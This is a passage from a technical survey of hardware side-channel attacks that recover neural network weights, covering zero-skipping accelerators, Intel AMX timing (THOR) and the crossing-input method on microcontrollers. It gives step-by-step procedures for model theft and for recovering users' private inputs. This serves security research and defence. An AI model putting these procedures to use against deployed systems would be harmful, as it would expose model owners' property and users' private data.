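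In BRIM's example, one lane needs four steps and the other three need one or two, so the whole group takes four. An attacker who times this group learns only about the slowest lane. But if the attacker can set three of the inputs to zero, those lanes take no steps and the remaining lane determines the time. The attacker can then test each lane in turn. This works on a chip with a single such group. A larger chip may apply the same input to many neurons in different groups, in which case the attacker again measures only the slowest of the lanes that receive it.

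Idle lanes waste hardware, so designers try to keep them busy. Manjunath and colleagues found that an earlier bit-serial design, Laconic, used only 60.2% of its capacity on average when running VGG-16. BRIM raises this to over 90% by replacing some weights with nearby values that take fewer steps, and by letting a lane that finishes early take over work from its neighbour. Zhuge and colleagues remove the waiting between rounds. In their chip, each processing element gets a new filter as soon as it finishes the last one, so in an example with 16 filters, one element handles five and another only three. This shortens the run by about 25%.

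These improvements can make the leak worse. Once lanes share their work, the running time comes closer to the total work divided by the number of lanes. A change to a weight that previously only lengthened a lane's idle time can now change the total running time. Sharing is rarely complete, though. *A Data-Driven Dynamic Execution Orchestration Architecture* (2026) describes a design whose processing elements work ahead without waiting for each other, but the slowest row still limits the design's speed.

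The difference between a sum and a maximum affects how far older evidence applies to current hardware. Potluri and Koushanfar surveyed attacks that steal neural networks through hardware, along with defences against them. They found that about 64% of the published work concerned processors that do one operation at a time, but most commercial accelerators work in parallel.

### Branches on values

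A branch is a point where a program or chip takes one of several possible paths. If the path taken depends on a number computed from the weights, the running time may depend on the weights too.

*BitFair* (2026) describes a bit-serial chip for virtual- and augmented-reality devices that stops some calculations early. ReLU turns every negative sum into zero, so the chip doesn't need to finish calculating those sums. In deep layers, more than half of the sums can be negative. Stopping early saves time but makes the running time depend on the sign of each sum. That sign depends on the weights, even in the first layer and even if no weight is zero.

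Some networks run only some of their parts for each input. In a mixture-of-experts network, a small part called the router sends each piece of input to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The router's weights determine which experts are used. If the experts are all the same size and the router always uses the same number of them, the amount of arithmetic does not change, but the selection can still affect the running time in other ways. *MICRO25 GateBleed Presentation* (2026), a set of slides on AMX, gives the mixture-of-experts language model Mixtral as an example and attributes the leak to the AMX unit's power control. It lists early exits as another source. These let a network stop before its last layer once its confidence score for an answer is high enough.

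A branch can also skip much more work than a single multiplication. Ahmad, Zhen and colleagues (*Sparse by Command*, 2026) built an accelerator for a self-driving network that receives one of six commands, such as "turn left" or "brake". The network's output channels are grouped into tiles of 16. For each command, a small extra network selects which of 182 tiles to run, and the chip skips the others. The running time falls from 9.12 milliseconds to between 3.74 and 4.44, depending on the command.

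By the definition above, this design leaks, because retraining the small network could change which tiles run and how long the chip takes. But it leaks very little about individual weights. Changing a weight inside a tile doesn't affect the running time if the same tiles still run. An attacker who tried all six commands would get six running times, each showing roughly how much of the network that command uses. Braking, for example, needs 23.9% of the full network's arithmetic, and a left turn needs 28.9%.

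Ordinary software can contain such branches too, for example when it checks whether a number is negative before applying ReLU. *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) replaces them with a fixed sequence of instructions, and notes that constant-time implementation has received little attention for neural networks compared with cryptography.

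### Compressed weights and memory traffic

A chip that never skips a multiplication can still leak information about its weights through timing if it stores them in compressed form. This compression leaves out the zeros, so there is less data to load, and loading is often the slowest part of the run.

*SupraSNN* (2026) describes an accelerator for spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. The accelerator stores only nonzero connections and works through a table that grows with their number. Increasing the proportion of nonzero connections by 24.89% added about 2.5 milliseconds to a run. As with a chip that checks only for zero weights, the total time gives an attacker information about the number of nonzero weights but not their positions.

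*Sparse-on-Dense* (2026) combines compressed weights with an ordinary dense array. The chip restores the zeros before the multiplications start, so the array does the same work for every set of weights. Whether such a chip leaks depends on whether loading or arithmetic takes longer. Suppose a layer has 65,536 one-byte weights plus an 8,192-byte bitmap, and the memory delivers 64 bytes per cycle. Loading takes 1,152 cycles if no weight is zero and 640 if half of them are.

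Suppose also that the array needs 712 cycles for its arithmetic, and that the chip loads the next layer's weights while it works on the current one. Each layer then takes as long as the slower of the two tasks. With half the weights zero, that is 712 cycles, and a few more zeros make no difference. The running time depends on the number of nonzero weights only when there are more than 37,376, or about 57% of the total. Timing this chip would therefore reveal the number of zeros in a lightly pruned network, but not in a heavily pruned one.

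### Clock and power control

Even when a computation takes the same number of cycles for all weights, its time in seconds can differ if the chip changes its clock speed. Processing different numbers draws different amounts of power, so a chip that slows down to stay within a power limit can take longer for some weights than for others. Chips also switch off idle units, and the time needed to power them back on explains the AMX delays that Kalyanapu and colleagues exploited. Those delays reveal when the unit was active, which is much less information than the values of the weights.

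### Designs in which zeros save no time

A dense array on a fixed schedule, such as the systolic array described earlier, has none of these features. Every number moves one step per cycle, and every multiplier finishes in one cycle. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) argues that accelerators generally work like this. Their control is set in advance, and dedicated circuits handle floating-point arithmetic and ReLU in a fixed number of cycles, so an attacker would see only coarse patterns, such as the total number of cycles for a layer. This is a fair description of dense accelerators, but not of chips such as those of Zhuge and Manjunath and their colleagues, where a layer's total cycle count depends on the weights.

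An accelerator can also detect zeros without leaking them through its running time if it uses gating instead of skipping. *Sparseloop* (Wu, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which multiplying two lists of six numbers takes six steps with or without gating. A power measurement might still reveal the zeros, because a gated unit uses less energy.

The "zero-skipping" array of *FPGA Co-Design for Efficient N:M Sparse and Quantized Model Inference* belongs in this group. When half the weights are zero, it avoids about half the multiplications, but nothing in the design makes the array finish sooner. The paper reports that sparsity made matrix multiplication 1.71 times as fast on an Nvidia GPU, but it gives no running times for its own array. *VUSA* (2025) explains that a systolic array cannot simply remove an element with a zero weight, because it still needs that element's registers,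 though not its multiplier, to keep the other numbers moving in step.

Some designs combine gating and skipping. In an example from *SparseMap* (2025), a chip multiplies two matrices, and two of the four rows in one of them contain only zeros. The chip skips those two rows, which halves the number of steps. For a zero in either of the other rows, the multiplier idles for that step. If the matrix with the all-zero rows held the weights, the running time would reveal the number of those rows but nothing about zeros elsewhere.

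Skipping zeros does not reveal where they are if the format fixes how many each group of weights contains. Nvidia's sparse format requires two zeros in every four neighbouring weights, so the hardware always skips half the multiplications. The GPU in the FPGA study took 0.21 milliseconds to multiply a large matrix in this format, compared with 0.36 for a dense one. An attacker could use the difference to tell that the owner had pruned the network, but not which weights the owner kept, because every choice requires the same amount of work.

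## Zero-skipping and the recovery of which weights are zero

In February 2025, Dizani and colleagues at North Carolina State University published THOR, which looks for zero weights by timing Intel's AMX unit. They tested it on a tiny network, and nobody has firmly established why zeros make AMX faster.

### Intel AMX and the effect of zeros

Intel first included Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX) in its Sapphire Rapids Xeon server processors, released in January 2023. Each core has its own AMX unit, so a program can use it without sending data to a separate chip.

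The unit works on tiles, which are blocks of up to 16 rows of 64 bytes each. A row holds 64 8-bit numbers or 32 BF16 numbers. A program loads a tile of inputs and a tile of weights, and a single instruction multiplies the two as matrices and adds the result to a third tile. For full BF16 tiles, this takes 16 × 16 × 32 = 8,192 individual multiplications. *DECA* (Gerogiannis, Eyerman and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a decompression unit next to each core, puts the time at 16 cycles, or 512 multiplications per cycle. It gives the same 16 cycles even when the input tile is only partly full.

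Dizani and colleagues ran a program with 1,000 tile multiplications on a Xeon Gold 5420+ processor and varied the share of zeros in the tiles.

| Share of zeros | Average time for 1,000 tile multiplications, in cycles | Cycles per tile multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54,005 | 54.0 |
| Half | 45,953 | 46.0 |
| All | 38,747 | 38.7 |

Replacing every number with zero shortened the run by 15,258 cycles (28%), or about 7.6 microseconds on a 2 GHz processor. The researchers saw signs of the effect in both BF16 and 8-bit arithmetic. They also tried the attack with several power settings and two versions of the server's firmware, and it worked with all of them.

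### Scoring random inputs

The victim in THOR is a service that runs a one-layer network with 64 inputs. Each input has one hidden weight, and the attacker wants to know which weights are zero.

The attacker could set one input to zero at a time, but each change would affect only one of the 64 weights, and the time difference would be very small. THOR instead compares pairs of random inputs that differ in every position, so each comparison tests all 64 weights at once. It works as follows:

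1. The attacker times an input of all zeros and an input with no zeros. The gap between them shows how much time the nonzero weights can add, and the attacker uses it to set a threshold.
2. The attacker generates a random pattern of zero and nonzero inputs, together with its complement, in which every zero becomes nonzero and every nonzero input becomes zero. The attacker times both, repeating the measurements to reduce noise.
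3. If the two times differ by less than the threshold, the attacker discards the pair. Otherwise, the attacker keeps the slower pattern.
4. Each position has two counters. The attacker goes through the kept pattern and adds one to a position's "nonzero" counter if its input is nonzero, and to its "zero" counter if not.
5. After many rounds, the attacker divides each position's nonzero count by its zero count. A ratio near 1 means the weight is probably zero, and a ratio well above 1 means it is probably nonzero.

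The slower pattern tends to have more nonzero inputs at nonzero weights. A zero weight doesn't affect which pattern is slower, so its input is nonzero in only about half of the kept patterns.

For example, a neuron might have the weights 0.5, 0, −0.3 and 4, on a chip that spends one cycle on each multiplication of two nonzero numbers. Each of the four inputs can be zero or nonzero, which gives 16 patterns, or eight complementary pairs. The table shows nonzero inputs as 1 and zero inputs as 0.

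| Pattern | Cycles | Complement | Cycles | The attacker keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 3 | 0000 | 0 | 1111 |
| 1110 | 2 | 0001 | 1 | 1110 |
| 1101 | 2 | 0010 | 1 | 1101 |
| 1011 | 3 | 0100 | 0 | 1011 |
| 0111 | 2 | 1000 | 1 | 0111 |
| 1100 | 1 | 0011 | 2 | 0011 |
| 1010 | 2 | 0101 | 1 | 1010 |
| 1001 | 2 | 0110 | 1 | 1001 |

In the eight kept patterns, the first input is nonzero six times and zero twice, which gives a ratio of 3. The third and fourth inputs have the same ratio. The second input is nonzero four times and zero four times, so its ratio is 1, and the attacker correctly concludes that the second weight is zero.

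A threshold of two cycles would keep only the patterns 1111 and 1011. The first, third and fourth inputs are nonzero in both, and the second in just one, so the scores separate after only two pairs, but the attacker would have discarded the other six. On a real machine, a threshold also removes the pairs whose order noise could most easily reverse.

The ratios are closer together with 64 weights, because each weight has less influence on the total. If 33 of the 64 are nonzero and the attacker keeps every pair, the input at a nonzero weight is nonzero in about 57% of the kept patterns, a ratio of 1.33, compared with an expected 50% at a zero weight. Even with perfectly precise timing, the attacker needs about 1,800 kept pairs for the midpoint between these two percentages to be three standard errors from each.

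### The result and its limits

After 5 minutes, THOR classified 60% of the 64 weights correctly, or about 38, compared with an average of 32 for random guessing. After 50 minutes, it classified all 64 correctly. Dizani and colleagues give the rate as 76.8 bits an hour, counting one bit for each weight.

The THOR paper compares this rate with 10.5 bits an hour for Hertzbleed, an earlier attack that exploits changes in a processor's clock speed. The comparison shows that THOR is fast for an attack of this type, but Hertzbleed's figure comes from attacking cryptographic software, so it is of little use for judging how quickly an attack can steal a neural network.

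Dizani and colleagues argue that Intel's SGX would not stop THOR, because running a network inside SGX leaves AMX's timing unchanged.

The attack has only worked on a single layer whose inputs the attacker controls, and from a program on the victim's own server. If many neurons shared the 64 inputs, the running time would depend on all the weights attached to each input. The scores would then show roughly how many of those weights are nonzero, but not which ones.

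THOR also cannot recover the size or sign of a nonzero weight. For example, weights of 0.5 and −4 produce the same scores. Gongye and colleagues recovered such values on another processor by exploiting its slow handling of numbers very close to zero, but Dizani and colleagues confirmed that this method does not work on AMX. Even finding only the zeros in a layer of 65,536 weights would take about five weeks at THOR's rate.

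### Why zeros make AMX faster

Dizani and colleagues suggest that AMX contains "a zero-skipping-like mechanism". In the simplest form of such a mechanism, the unit would skip multiplications by zero and finish sooner.

Work by Intel researchers makes this unlikely. Gerogiannis and colleagues, most of whom work at Intel, write that AMX needs complete tiles with the zeros included and cannot handle zeros in irregular positions. AbouElhamayed, Dotzel and colleagues (2025), from Cornell University and Intel Labs, write that irregular zeros still require the full computation unless a program handles them specially. Their program, *SparAMX*, runs pruned language models on AMX by storing the weights in compressed form and putting the zeros back before AMX multiplies. It generates text up to 1.42 times as fast as standard software, mainly because it loads less data from memory. Neither group compared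 AMX's speed on tiles with different shares of zeros, so their work does not rule out a small effect.

THOR's measurements also fit poorly with simple skipping. AMX does 512 BF16 multiplications in each cycle. If half the numbers are zero at random, some of those 512 multiplications will almost certainly involve two nonzero numbers, and a unit that waits for its slowest multiplier would save almost no time. But tiles with half zeros saved 8,052 cycles, or 53% of the saving from all zeros. To save that much by skipping, AMX would have to pack the nonzero multiplications together, which requires a much more complicated design. Even with all zeros, each tile multiplication took 38.7 cycles, more than twice the 16 that Gerogiannis and colleagues give.

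The other explanation involves the power management that makes AMX slow to start after an idle period. Dizani and colleagues could clearly measure the effect of zeros only when the unit was in this low-power ("cold") state. *Exploiting Intel AMX Power Gating* (Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the same group a month later, reports that timing depends slightly on the numbers being multiplied when the unit is in the deep sleep states, and that this dependence disappears as the unit warms up. A unit that skipped multiplications by zero should do so whether it was warm or cold.

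Dizani and colleagues suspect that AMX has its own clock, which gradually speeds up to match the processor's. When they fixed the processor's clock at 2 GHz, the first AMX multiplications took as long as they would at 1 GHz, later ones took as long as they would at 1.3 GHz, and only then did the unit reach full speed. They also found that the time it takes to reach full speed depends on the numbers being multiplied, so a separate clock could explain why a cold unit's speed depends on those numbers.

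An attacker counts the processor's cycles, so a multiplication that takes 16 AMX cycles appears to take 32 while AMX runs at half speed. Suppose AMX runs at half speed for the first 600 multiplications if no weights are zero, but only for the first 200 if all are. The second run is 400 × 16 = 6,400 processor cycles shorter, even though AMX does every multiplication in both. Multiplying zeros uses less energy, which might allow the clock to speed up sooner. This would also explain why half as many zeros saved about half as much time, but nobody has shown that AMX's clock works this way.

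Hertzbleed relies on a similar effect in the processor's main clock, which can slow down when the data require more power. Turning off Turbo Boost, the feature that raises the main clock's speed, prevents Hertzbleed. THOR still worked with Turbo Boost off, and the timing difference remained when the researchers fixed the processor's frequency. So if a clock is responsible, it is probably AMX's own.

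Timing a longer run could help decide between the two explanations. If AMX skips zeros, 10,000 tile multiplications should show a gap of about 150,000 cycles between tiles with no zeros and tiles of all zeros, ten times the gap for 1,000. If the gap arises only while the unit is warming up, it should stop growing once the unit is warm.

Some details don't fit the power explanation well either. Kalyanapu and colleagues write that a single multiplication warms the unit up, which is hard to reconcile with a clock that catches up in stages. In their paper on GATEBLEED, an attack that exploits AMX's wake-up delays, they say that THOR uses the unit's lowest power state. However, THOR worked with Lenovo's June 2024 firmware update installed, and that update blocks attacks that rely on the three lowest power states. Either THOR can use a higher power state, or the update doesn't fully remove the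 effect.

Dizani and colleagues reported THOR to Intel in May 2024, and Intel confirmed their findings. They do not say whether Intel explained the cause.

The same laboratory again attributed AMX's timing to zero-skipping in February 2026, when Asher and colleagues published FeatureBleed, an attack that targets private facts about people. As evidence, they report that a tile multiplication uses 12 nanojoules when all the numbers are zero and 15 when they are all ones, and that zeros save energy even at a fixed clock speed. This does not show that AMX saves time by skipping, because gating would also save energy, as would the reduced electrical switching in an ordinary multiplier that receives zeros. Intel confirmed these findings as well and recommended software defences.

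A 2026 article by Kalyanapu and colleagues on GATEBLEED rules out the values in the tiles as the cause of AMX's long wake-up delays, but leaves open whether those values slightly change the timing of a cold unit, the question that matters for THOR. As of December 2026, no outside group appears to have repeated THOR's measurements.

The evidence favours power management over literal zero-skipping, mainly because the effect fades as the unit warms up. Kalyanapu and colleagues wait about 20 milliseconds for AMX to enter its deepest sleep state. An attacker who waited that long before each timing could make at most 150,000 timings in 50 minutes. If other users' requests arrived on the same core at regular intervals, more than 50 times a second, the unit would never reach that state, and the attacker might see little or no timing difference.

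### What a map of zeros is worth

The attack produces a map with one bit per weight, showing whether that weight is zero. The map's usefulness depends mostly on whether the owner has pruned the network.

Gerogiannis and colleagues report that developers can easily remove up to 95% of the weights in ResNet50, an older image-recognition network, and 60 to 70% of those in large language models without much loss of accuracy. AbouElhamayed and colleagues, however, describe methods for language models that remove up to 50% of the weights and often reduce accuracy, for example by 3.47% in the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2.

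The bitmap in a compressed network is exactly this map, and a list of the nonzero values accompanies it. If each value takes Q bits and a share d of the weights is nonzero, storage requires

Q × d + 1

bits per original weight, where the 1 is the map. With 16-bit values and half the weights pruned, that is 9 bits, so the map makes up 11% of the stored network. With 4-bit values and 70% of the weights pruned, it is 2.2 bits, and the map makes up 45%. An attacker with the map could therefore have almost half of a heavily compressed network's data.

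A map of the zero weights is not enough to reproduce the network, because the attacker still needs the values of the other weights. It does show which weights the owner considered important enough to keep, and it leaves fewer values to find. If the owner has pruned 90% of a layer with 65,536 weights, about 6,550 remain unknown. An attacker training a substitute network could fix the known zeros and train only the rest, though Dizani and colleagues did not test whether this helps.

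The map of zero weights would be much more useful to an attacker if the owner had started from a published model. If the owner pruned that model and left the remaining weights unchanged, the attacker could download the original, set the same weights to zero, and have an exact copy. Further training after pruning would prevent this, because it changes the remaining values.

A map of which weights are zero can also help identify a network. If half the weights are zero and the zeros are independent, an unrelated network has a one in 2⁶⁴ chance of matching the map at 64 given positions. A company that suspected a rival of running a stolen copy of its pruned network could use such a match as evidence, provided it could time the rival's service precisely enough.

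A dense, unpruned network has very few weights that are exactly zero in a floating-point format, so the map would be almost entirely ones and the attacker would learn almost nothing from it.

Quantization changes this somewhat, because it rounds small weights to zero. Suppose the weights in a group follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the largest is 4σ. In 8-bit format the scale is 4σ/127, so weights within half a step of zero, or about 0.016σ, round to zero. These are about 1.3% of the weights. In a 4-bit format with integers from −7 to 7, the scale is 4σ/7, so weights within 0.29σ of zero round to zero, or about 22%. AMX does not multiply 4-bit numbers directly, but a program can convert them to 8-bit numbers first, which preserves the zeros.

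For a dense 4-bit network, the map would therefore show the positions of the smallest fifth or so of the weights. This is about 0.77 bits of information per weight, compared with 0.1 for the 8-bit network. These small weights usually contribute least to the outputs, and the attacker would still not know the size or sign of the other 78%.

Dizani and colleagues suggest that the map might also reveal patterns in the training data or help an attacker design inputs that make the network give wrong answers. They did not demonstrate either use.

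## Recovering weight values from the input at which a neuron switches off

An attacker who knows which weights are zero still has to find the values of the others. They can do this if they can tell from each run whether ReLU has switched a particular neuron on or off. Each run reveals only one bit, but the attacker chooses the input and can search for the exact point at which the neuron switches.

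Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.3 on one input, x, and a bias of −1. If the attacker sets the other inputs to zero, the neuron's sum is 0.3x − 1. The attacker has seen that the neuron is off at x = 0 and on at x = 8, and repeatedly tests the midpoint of the remaining range.

| Input tried | Sum | Neuron | The switch lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | On | 0 and 4 |
| 2 | −0.4 | Off | 2 and 4 |
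| 3 | −0.1 | Off | 3 and 4 |
| 3.5 | 0.05 | On | 3 and 3.5 |
| 3.25 | −0.025 | Off | 3.25 and 3.5 |

Each run halves the range, so 20 runs narrow it to less than 0.00001. The input at which the sum changes sign is the crossing input. At that point wx + b = 0, so

w/b = −1/x

The crossing input here is 3.333, which gives a weight-to-bias ratio of −0.3. The attacker repeats the search for each input to find every weight as a multiple of the bias. They can also find the sign of the bias, because with all inputs at zero the neuron is on if the bias is positive and off if it is negative. The size of the bias stays hidden, since a neuron with a weight of 0.6 and a bias of −2, for example, has the same crossing input.

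### Zeros missing from memory traffic

Maji and colleagues, who used this method on small processors, credit a very similar idea to Hua and colleagues, whose 2018 attack targeted an accelerator on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. The accelerator wrote each layer's activations to external memory but left out the zeros to save traffic, so it wrote one fewer value when a neuron switched off. An attacker who could watch the writes would notice the change even if the chip encrypted the data.

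The networks were convolutional, so each filter produced many outputs by sliding across the image. If one pixel is nonzero and all the others are zero, every output that the pixel does not reach equals the bias. With a 3 by 3 filter, a pixel in the middle of the image reaches nine outputs, each through a different weight. As the attacker raises the pixel's value, the number of nonzero outputs changes at up to nine values, and the attacker cannot immediately tell which value belongs to which weight. A corner pixel avoids this problem if the chip adds no padding around the image, because it then reaches only one output, through one weight. The pixel next to it reaches two outputs, one of them through the weight the attacker has just found.

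Timing contributed little to this recovery of weights, because the information about their values came from the missing zeros.

The HuffDuff attack, which works out filter sizes, also relies on missing zeros, but it changes the position of the nonzero pixel instead of its value. *NeuroPlug* lists both data volume and timing among HuffDuff's signals. Earlier attacks worked out layer sizes from the amount of data a chip moved. That fails on a pruned and compressed network, because the amount then depends on the number of nonzero values.

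*SparseLock* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2023), which proposes a defence, explains how HuffDuff gets around this. The attacker moves one nonzero pixel across an otherwise blank image and counts the nonzero outputs at each position. In a one-dimensional image with a filter of 2k + 1 weights, a pixel at position a can affect a + k outputs if a is at most k, and 2k + 1 outputs if a is greater than k. With five weights, the pixel can affect three outputs from position 1, four from position 2, and five from position 3 onwards. With seven weights, the number doesn't level off until position 4. Pruning and ReLU lower these counts, but the position at which they level off still reveals the filter's size.

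### Mantissas from multiplication times

Maji and colleagues found crossing inputs by measuring time instead of memory traffic. Their main target was the ATmega328P, an 8-bit microcontroller on the Arduino Uno hobbyist board. A microcontroller is a small, cheap processor that runs one program on one device. The ATmega328P has no floating-point circuits, so it multiplies floating-point numbers in software, which takes about 148 cycles on average per multiplication. The attacker uses a power recording to separate the operations and then works only with their durations.

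In floating point, the weight 0.2598 is 1.039 × 2⁻², with a mantissa of 1.039 and an exponent of −2. On this processor, the duration of a multiplication depends on the two mantissas but not on the exponents. The researchers timed 128 evenly spaced weight mantissas, from 1 to just under 2, with each of 128 input mantissas and put the 16,384 durations in a table. No two weight mantissas had the same series of 128 durations.

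To find a hidden weight's mantissa, the attacker measures how long it takes to multiply the weight by each of 128 inputs, then picks the series in the table that correlates best with these timings. The attacker can submit only whole numbers from 0 to 255, but those from 128 to 255 cover all 128 input mantissas. The recovered mantissa has seven bits after the leading 1, as many as BF16 stores, and the rounding causes an error of less than 1%.

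The attacker still lacks the weight's sign and exponent. A mantissa of 1.039 could belong to 0.2598, to −0.2598 or to 66.5.

### Three rounds of crossing inputs

ReLU supplies the rest, because on this processor it takes fewer cycles for a positive sum than for a negative one. Maji and colleagues work through a neuron with five weights:

| Parameter | True value |
|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.2598 |
| w₂ | −0.2088 |
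| w₃ | −0.0170 |
| w₄ | 0.2951 |
| w₅ | 0.0088 |
| b | −50.90 |

In the first round, the attacker sets all inputs but one to zero, raises that input from 0 to 255 in steps of one, and watches for the ReLU time to change. For w₁ this happens at 196, and for w₄ at 173. At both crossings the weighted input cancels the same bias, so w₁ × 196 ≈ w₄ × 173, and

w₄/w₁ ≈ 196/173 = 1.133

The true ratio is 1.136. The small error arises because the attacker can submit only whole numbers, while the exact crossings are at about 195.95 and 172.5.

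The mantissas make the result more precise. The table gave 1.0391 for w₁ and 1.1797 for w₄, so w₄/w₁ must be 1.1353 times some power of two. The crossings show that this power is 1, and the ratio is therefore 1.1353. In general, if m is a weight's mantissa, x its crossing input and e its exponent, the attacker calculates

e₄ − e₁ = log₂((m₁/m₄) × (x₁/x₄))

and rounds to the nearest whole number. This rounding makes the method tolerant of imprecise crossings. If a weight's crossing appeared at 5, the exact value could be anywhere between 4 and 5. That is a poor estimate of the weight, but it is usually good enough to choose between one power of two and the next.

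The other three weights show no crossing in the first round. Two of them, w₂ and w₃, have the same sign as the bias, so they only push the sum further from zero. The third, w₅, has the opposite sign but is too small, since even an input of 255 adds only 2.2 to a bias of −50.9.

The second round starts with the neuron switched on. The attacker sets the first input to 255, which brings the sum to about 15.3, and then raises the second input. Its negative weight pulls the sum down, and the neuron switches off at 74. The first input is 59 steps past its own crossing of 196, so 74 steps of w₂ cancel 59 steps of w₁:

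w₂/w₁ ≈ −59/74 = −0.797

The true value is −0.804. This round fails for w₃, because an input of 255 lowers the sum by only 4.3.

For weights as small as w₃ and w₅, the third round holds the small weight's input at 255 and looks for the crossing of the first input again. With w₃ the crossing moves from 196 to 213. It comes later, so w₃ must have the same sign as the bias. With w₅ it moves to 188, so w₅ has the opposite sign. The distance gives the size:

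w₃/w₁ ≈ (196 − 213)/255 = −0.067

w₅/w₁ ≈ (196 − 188)/255 = 0.031

The second of these is about 7% too low because a shift of eight steps is a coarse measurement. Correcting it with the mantissa, as before, gives 0.0338, which matches the true ratio.

| Parameter | Round and crossing input | Value recovered | Value recovered, divided by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | First, 196 | 1.0391 | 0.2598 |
| w₂ | Second, 74 | −0.8320 | −0.2080 |
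| w₃ | Third, 213 | −0.0679 | −0.0170 |
| w₄ | First, 173 | 1.1797 | 0.2949 |
| w₅ | Third, 188 | 0.0352 | 0.0088 |
| b | From w₁ and its crossing | −203.66 | −50.91 |

One sweep of an input takes 256 runs. The attacker can time every ReLU separately, so the same sweep works for every neuron in the layer. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, the first round would take about 200,000 runs.

Maji and colleagues write that the three rounds determine all the weights, but very small weights are hard to measure. In this neuron, a weight below about 0.001 would move the first input's crossing by less than one step. The attacker could instead hold the first input at 195, just short of its crossing, and search with the fifth input. Because w₅ is about 30 times smaller than w₁, the fifth input's crossing moves about 30 times as far. Some neurons have no crossing. If every weight and the bias are positive,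 the neuron is on for every input from 0 to 255.

### The unknown scale factor

All the recovered values in the example are four times too large because the attacker doesn't know the exponent of w₁ and treats it as zero. The attacker cannot learn it from crossing inputs, since multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by the same positive number changes the size of its sum but not where the sum reaches zero.

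The wrong scale does no harm in a hidden layer because the next layer's weights compensate for it. If the real neuron's sum is 3 and the copy's is 12, ReLU passes both on unchanged. The attacker then recovers the next layer's weights from the copy's activations. Where the real network has a weight of 0.8, the attacker finds 0.2, and both contribute 2.4 to the next neuron's sum. Each hidden neuron can have its own scale factor.

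A classifier predicts the class with the largest sum at the last layer. If all the copy's output sums are four times too large, the predicted class doesn't change, but it could if the outputs had different scale factors. Maji and colleagues point out that the comparison that finds the largest output leaks further timing information, which an attacker can use to recover the factors. For a network that outputs a quantity such as a price, the scale matters, but an attacker could work it out from a single known output.

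### Integer and binary weights

Many networks on small devices use integers, which hardware usually multiplies in a fixed time. Fixed multiplication times rule out the mantissa step, but ReLU still takes longer for one sign than for the other. Maji and colleagues give an example with 4-bit integer weights from −8 to 7 and an 8-bit integer bias. There are so few combinations of weight and bias that the attacker can list the crossing input for each one in advance. This list works for any processor, unlike the table of multiplication times, which is specific to one type of processor.

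The example neuron has a bias of 108 and nine weights. Five are negative and have crossings at 108, 36, 18, 16 and 14. Only a bias of 108 can produce all five crossings, and with that bias the corresponding weights must be −1, −3, −6, −7 and −8. To find the positive weights, the attacker sets the input with weight −1 to 200, which brings the sum to −92. The weights 2, 4 and 5 then have crossings at 46, 23 and 19. The remaining weight is zero and has no crossing.

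The crossings do not always determine a neuron's bias uniquely. Without the weight of −1, for example, the other four crossings in the first round would fit a bias of 106, 107 or 108, and the attacker would have to test combinations of inputs to decide between them.

In a binary network, every weight is either 1 or −1. The processor takes extra cycles to negate an input when the weight is −1, so the attacker can read all the weights from the operation times and has to search only for the bias. For example, if a neuron with weights 1 and −1 switches on when the first input reaches 33 and the second is zero, its bias is −33.

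Maji and colleagues tested the method on a complete two-layer network that recognises handwritten digits. They recovered every weight and bias with less than 1% error in the floating-point version, and exactly in the fixed-point (integer) and binary versions.

They also measured two 32-bit processors, an ARM Cortex-M0+ and a RISC-V chip of their own design. Both do floating-point arithmetic in software. On both, multiplication times still depended on the mantissas and ReLU times on the sign, so the researchers concluded that the attack on weights would work on these processors too.

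The same multiplication times can also expose a user's private inputs, because the attacker can use the table in reverse. The attacker finds an input's exponent by timing the input's conversion from an integer to floating point. The ATmega328P divides the integer by 128, then doubles the result until it reaches at least 1. An input of 40 takes two doublings (0.3125, 0.625, 1.25), so its exponent is 5. The researchers recovered ordinary colour photographs this way on the ATmega328P. The attack is difficult on the Cortex-M0+, where conversion times reveal almost nothing, and on the RISC-V chip, where conversion always takes the same time.

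### From microcontrollers to accelerators

None of these three processors is an AI accelerator. They do one operation at a time, and their slow software arithmetic makes the durations vary. Maji and colleagues suggest that larger tables and carefully chosen inputs might make an attack possible on hardware that runs many operations in parallel, but they did not try it. Many accelerators also have the fixed-time circuits for floating-point arithmetic and ReLU that Lee and colleagues describe.

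This rules out the mantissa step on such accelerators, but not necessarily the search for crossing inputs. That search requires only some sign that the neuron has switched, and on a chip that skips zero activations, the sign can come from the next layer instead of the ReLU circuit. In the earlier example of a neuron that feeds 100 others, the whole run becomes 100 cycles longer at the crossing input.

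With many neurons in the layer, the attacker would see a jump for each one and would have to work out which jumps belong to the same neuron. Suppose two neurons with negative biases produce jumps at 4 and 6 on the first input, and at 3 and 10 on the second. The attacker doesn't know whether the neuron with a jump at 4 has its other jump at 3 or at 10. If a neuron's crossings on the two inputs are p and q, it switches whenever

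x₁/p + x₂/q = 1

The attacker can therefore set the first input to 2, half of 4, and search along the second input again. If 4 and 10 belong to the same neuron, the jumps move to 5 and 2. If 4 and 3 belong to the same neuron, they move to 1.5 and 6.67.

Because of timing noise, each measurement must be repeated many times. If run times have a spread of 10,000 cycles, detecting a gap of 100 cycles at six standard errors takes 720,000 runs. A binary search over 256 possible inputs has eight steps, so finding one crossing would take about 5.8 million runs, or 1.6 hours at a thousand runs per second. On a chip with many parallel lanes, the gap would be even smaller.

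### Exponential functions inside an enclave

Large language models often use activation functions other than ReLU. Many of these, such as the sigmoid function, calculate an exponential. Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) showed in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* that exponentials have boundaries that an attacker can search for in much the same way.

The attacked networks ran inside an enclave, the protected area that Intel's SGX creates for a program. The standard exponential function for SGX programs has 11 exits, and its input determines which one it takes. If the input is above about 88.72, the result is too large for a 32-bit number and the function stops after 17 instructions. If the input is below about −103.97, the result is too small and the function stops after 18. Ordinary inputs take more instructions.

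The attacker controls the operating system and uses SGX-Step to interrupt the enclave after every instruction and see which 4-kilobyte page of memory each instruction uses. By counting the instructions on the page that holds the exponential function, the attacker learns which exit the function took. This signal consists of page accesses and instruction counts, not time, and it has no noise. The attacker doesn't need the network's outputs, but must know the program's code and be able to submit very large numbers.

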